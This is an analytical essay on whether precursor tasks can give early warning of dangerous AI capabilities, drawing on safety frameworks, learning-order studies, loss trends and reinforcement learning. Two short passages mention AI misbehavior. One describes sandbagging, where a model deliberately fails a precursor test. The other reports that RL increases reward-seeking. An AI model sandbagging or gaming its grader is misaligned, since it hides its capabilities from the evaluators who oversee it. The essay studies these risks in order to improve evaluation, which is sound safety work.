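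*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such tests, in which the developer sets a capability threshold at which misuse becomes possible and matches it to a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it lacks the capability and needs no extra safeguards. If the test tasks are easier than the real attack, this argument depends on the order of skills just as an early warning does, because it fails if a model can gain the dangerous capability before it passes the test. The argument needs no lead time because it concerns only what the model can do now.

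*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a paper from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, makes the most direct proposal for precursor tasks. It suggests breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities" and sorting these into zones by how close they are to the final one. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as their own tests revealed it. The institutes would protect the information more strictly as models moved through the zones.

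*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing the thresholds in developers' frameworks with a standard list of precursors. If a model had certain precursors, the developer would pause unless it could make a well-supported argument that the model was still safe.

Pistillo defines a precursor as a "but for" skill, one without which the model could not perform the dangerous action. By this definition, a precursor can never appear after the dangerous capability, but it is hard to find skills that meet the definition. The case for the order also rests on causal reasoning rather than measurements from training runs. In 22 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, a composite task came before at least one of its parts, even though the parts look like ideal "but for" skills because the researchers built the composite from them. A model may solve the composite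 in some other way, or the test for the part may be harder than the step that the composite needs. Either could also happen with a skill chosen as a precursor to a dangerous capability. For example, a test of planning might require a written plan, while a model could carry out an attack without writing one.

Pistillo also considers the practical objections that experts understand capabilities too poorly to write a complete list of precursors, that capabilities may appear faster than anyone can update the list, and that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Pistillo proposes starting with the precursors experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would produce a list sooner but wouldn't show whether models learn the listed skills in the expected order.

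Apollo Research reports that the paper on zones was selected for a conference on safety frameworks held by the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. That shows some official interest, but it doesn't mean the institute adopted the proposal. All the frameworks and proposals described so far predate Liu and colleagues' April 2026 comparison of learning orders, so none could have drawn on it.

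### How often would the order reverse?

Correlations between whole rankings give only a rough idea of how often a precursor would come too late. Suppose that every pair of skills has a usual order and that each run reverses it with the same probability q. Two runs agree on a pair if both follow the usual order or both reverse it, so

share of pairs in the same order = (1 − q)² + q².

The table applies this to the highest, average and lowest correlations that Liu and colleagues found at a threshold of 80% accuracy:

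| Rank correlation between two models | Pairs in the same order | Reversals per run, if all pairs were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | About 89% | About 6% |
| 0.81 | About 81% | About 11% |
| 0.64 | About 73% | About 16% |

Many of the 4,095 pairs among 91 tasks combine a very easy task with a very hard one, which raises the average stability of the order. But an evaluator has to rely on one particular pair, whose order could be much less stable.

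Evaluators also have a reason to avoid the pairs of skills whose order is most stable. Models learn to copy text long before they could carry out a cyberattack, but every capable model can copy text, so an evaluator can't use that skill to judge how close a model is to being able to attack. A useful precursor has to appear fairly close to the dangerous capability, and skills that appear close together are the most likely to change order between runs.

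This trade-off is easiest to see if training is measured in doublings. A skill that appears after 20 billion tokens is one doubling later than a skill that appears after 10 billion. Suppose the dangerous capability follows the precursor by g doublings on average, and the acquisition time of each varies independently across seeds with a standard deviation of σ doublings. If both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the order reverses is

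P(reversal) = Φ(−g / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 is there because both times vary.

If the average gap is one doubling and the standard deviation is half a doubling, the order reverses in about 8% of runs. If the standard deviation is a full doubling, it reverses in about 24%. To keep reversals below 1%, the model would need about three times as much training to gain the dangerous capability as to pass the precursor in the first case (an average gap of 1.6 doublings), and about ten times as much in the second (3.3 doublings).

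Nobody knows the value of σ for a frontier model. If two-thirds of runs learn a skill within a factor of 1.7 of its typical time, as in the earlier illustration based on a correlation of 0.81, σ is about 0.8 doublings. A precursor that comes one doubling ahead on average would then fail to give early warning in about 18% of runs.

These figures also assume that the two acquisition times are unrelated. If some runs learn everything early, both skills move together and reversals become rarer. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two times, the 8% falls to 2% and the 24% to 16%. The correlation could also be negative, which would make reversals more common. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* suggests that skills compete for capacity in small models and that the seed influences which ones the model learns. A correlation of −0.5 would raise the 8% to 12%. Researchers would have to measure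 both skills in the same runs to find the actual correlation.

The composite tasks show how often the expected order failed, though only for simple skills. If each of the 76 cases involves two parts, there are 152 ways to pair a composite with one of its parts. The composite came first in 25 of these pairs, so an evaluator who picked one part at random as a precursor would have seen the composite appear before it 16% of the time. Leaving out the composites that ask for reversed words, which models hardly ever learned, raises this to about 24%. Both rates probably understate how often a warning would fail, because they count a composite that appeared at the same checkpoint as its part as a success, even though the part would have given no warning.

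A precursor task can also fail to give warning because a run never learns it. Otherwise identical runs can split into some that have a skill and some that lack it, so a run might gain the dangerous capability in another way without ever passing the precursor task.

The same kind of split makes it risky to conclude from one run that models of a given size can't gain a capability. If 20% of runs at some size gain a dangerous capability, a developer who trains one model of that size has an 80% chance of seeing no sign of it, even though a second run with the same recipe could gain it.

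Larger models may acquire skills more consistently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the 0.5B Qwen models split into two groups on MMLU when 10% of the training data was practice questions, while the 1.5B models consistently scored around or above the level of guessing. But greater size helps most with skills a model is easily large enough to learn. The most worrying capabilities of a frontier model are likely to be its newest ones, which it may be only just large enough to learn.

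Showing that a precursor is reliable would take many runs. Ten runs without a reversal in the order are still consistent with a true reversal rate of about 31%, and ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 72 runs without one. Training that many is feasible for small models but hardly for a frontier model.

### Lead time within a run

Even a perfectly stable order doesn't determine how far ahead a warning would come. If every run learned the precursor skill just before the dangerous capability, the order would correlate perfectly between runs, but the warning would come too late to be useful.

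Suppose a developer tests a model each time its total training has grown by 25%, or about 0.32 doublings. If the two skills appear one doubling apart on average, and the timing of each varies independently with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the lead would be shorter than one interval in about 17% of runs, including the 8% in which the order reverses. With a standard deviation of a full doubling, the figure would rise to about 32%. The developer might then discover both skills in the same round of tests. More frequent testing would reduce this risk but would give no extra time to respond.

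If a dangerous capability improved slowly, the developer could watch its score rise, but some skills improve suddenly. In one of the 410M Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the probability of a correct copy jumped between neighboring checkpoints.

The same researchers trained transformers on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to its neighbors. When they made the rows longer but kept the number of tokens per batch the same, the loss fell abruptly instead of smoothly. With rows of 512 cells, the model learned immediately once the researchers directed its attention to the right cells, which suggests that finding those cells was the obstacle. Many dangerous tasks, such as working through a large body of code, also require a model to find a few relevant details in a long input. The ability to do them might therefore appear abruptly, although cellular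 automata are weak evidence for that.

### Lead time between models

A precursor may also appear in one model and the dangerous capability in the next. The lead time is then months or years, depending on how fast developers improve their models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows how much that pace can change. Writing for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and colleagues analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen text from OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

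Suppose models pass a precursor task at one loss and gain a dangerous capability when the loss is 0.05 lower. The capability would follow the precursor by about 27 months at the earlier rate, but by less than four months at the later rate. The order is the same in both cases, but a response that takes a year to prepare would be ready in time only at the earlier rate.

The finding does not establish a sevenfold cut in warning time. The set of unseen text was small, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the shape of the curve might be due to the measurement, but doubts it. Two broader measures of capability, the ECI and MCI indices, also stayed on trend. METR suggested in December that this could be because models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till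 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article. If these indices are the better guide, the time between two capabilities may have changed much less than the loss suggests.

The faster fall in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. That would make the acceleration less likely to continue. But evaluators could still get little warning, because a sudden burst of delayed progress could bring a precursor and a dangerous capability within a few months of each other even if the long-term trend stayed the same.

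A deliberate slowdown could create this kind of backlog. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below certain limits until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were later relaxed or broken, a company could catch up very quickly. The limit would therefore delay the next capabilities, but might leave less time between them once it ended.

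Loss can't replace precursor tasks either, since it doesn't show which capabilities a model has. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A series of precursor tasks could help predict this if researchers knew the order in which models learn the tasks and how far apart they learn them.

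### From small models to frontier systems

The comparison of task orders included models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues found similar learning in models with up to 175 billion, but only for broad groups of tokens, so their result doesn't show the order in which models learn tasks.

The average correlation of 0.81 could underestimate how closely a new model's order will match its predecessor's, because it includes pairs of very different sizes, and the larger models in the study agreed more closely with each other. It could also be an overestimate, because a new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in training data, design and training method, and researchers may not have compared models that differ in some of these ways.

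The tasks differ even more than the models do. The comparison used questions with short, exact answers, while a cyberattack or a biological weapon project would require many steps and decisions. A model that can answer questions about each step of an attack might still fail to recover when one goes wrong, so testing the steps separately could miss the difficulty of combining them.

It's also hard to tell when a model has gained a dangerous capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems as "not fully mature" and notes that the worst behavior found in testing is usually only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. Test results depend on how well evaluators prompt the model and which tools they provide. If evaluators draw out the dangerous skill more fully than its precursor, the dangerous skill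 can show up first in tests even though the model learned the precursor first.

Evaluators often use harmless proxy tasks because testing the real task would be unethical. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how much AI could help people cause harm, warns that results on such proxies don't always predict real-world outcomes. It proposes measuring how similar a proxy is to the real task and requiring it to predict results on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. If the predictions are well calibrated, an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. By the usual conversion, a proxy that only just met this standard would put about 67% of pairs in the right order, which is useful for research but too weak for a decision based on a single proxy.

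A model could also fail a precursor task on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that tracks "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would under real conditions. A model that did this on a precursor task would give no warning, even if models always learned skills in the same order.

### Reinforcement learning

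After pretraining, developers usually train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and that pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. The studies of acquisition order described so far cover pretraining, or small models trained from scratch, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

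The gap is large because reinforcement learning has produced major gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly finds little change in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A schedule of precursors based only on pretraining could have shown almost no progress through much of that period.

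Reinforcement learning may change the order as well as the timing, because developers choose which tasks to reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began to improve faster around when developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. But an index based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on this kind of task. If so, models could learn a skill that developers train directly before an easier one that they don't, and a precursor chosen from an earlier model would then appear too late to give warning.

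No published study appears to compare the order in which capabilities, or kinds of misbehavior, emerge across repeated reinforcement learning runs. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning for production models increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. This finding doesn't show whether milder reward-seeking reliably comes before more serious misbehavior, or whether another run would develop the same behaviors in the same order.

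### Using several precursors

An evaluator can make reversals less damaging by tracking several precursors and raising the alarm as soon as the model passes any of them. In the 76 composite cases, relying on one randomly chosen part would have failed 16% of the time. Tracking both parts would have failed in only three cases (4%), where the composite came before both, again ignoring ties.

Monitoring several precursors helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Suppose three precursors each come one doubling before the dangerous capability on average, and all four acquisition times vary independently with a standard deviation of one doubling. A single precursor fails to appear before the dangerous capability in 24% of runs. All three fail in about 7% of runs, compared with 1.4% if the failures were independent, because a run that gains the dangerous capability unusually early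 is likely to gain it before all three precursors. If the standard deviation is half a doubling, using three precursors instead of one reduces failures from about 8% of runs to about 1%.

Adding precursors also makes the alarm go off earlier. In the example with a standard deviation of one doubling, the first of the three precursors appears on average 1.85 doublings before the dangerous capability, so the model would gain the capability after about 3.6 times as much training as it had at the first alarm. Choosing precursors with a wider average gap has a similar drawback. Some models would set off the alarm and finish training without gaining the capability.

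How often an alarm can acceptably be wrong depends on the response it triggers. An alarm that stops a training run has to be fairly precise because a false one is expensive, but one that leads only to more frequent and thorough tests can be wrong much more often. The zones Pistillo and Stix propose fit this second use, since the response would become stricter as a model moved closer to the dangerous capability.

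### Models ahead of schedule

Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to monitor whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule. This could work better than relying on one precursor, because averaging over many tasks greatly reduces the noise. If each task's acquisition time varies independently around the run's general pace with a standard deviation of half a doubling, an average over 25 tasks would measure that pace to within about 0.1 doublings, or 7%. A developer could then notice that a run was learning 20% faster than earlier ones and test for dangerous capabilities sooner. But a dangerous capability's acquisition time would still vary by half a doubling around that pace, so the monitor couldn't pinpoint when it would appear.

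Simple tasks could also show why a model has stopped improving. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model stops improving on math word problems, its overall score doesn't show whether the trouble is with numbers, planning or language. Testing each skill separately might show this, and an evaluator could do the same with the parts of a dangerous task to see which ones a model still can't do. A model that could do all the parts might still be unable to combine them.

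The need for comparable earlier runs seriously limits the use of a schedule. Models from different developers can reach the same stage after very different numbers of tokens, so one developer's schedule can't simply be applied to another's model. A developer's own schedule may also go out of date when the data or training method changes. Early progress may not predict how a run ends, either. In the 410M Pythia runs, forecasts from the training maps were unreliable until at least 84% of the way through training.

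Outside evaluators would also need access to models during training. Apollo Research argues that independent evaluations of training runs should become a standard part of AI safety. Evaluators could then find a precursor months before a model's release. If they tested only the finished model, they might find the precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time.

The greatest danger in using precursor tasks is wrongly concluding that a model lacks the dangerous capability because it fails the precursor. A developer might save money by testing for the dangerous capability only after a model passes the precursor task. If the order reverses in 8% of runs, the tests would start too late in those runs, even with no delay between checkpoints. Developers therefore have to test for the dangerous capability directly while a model is still failing the precursor.
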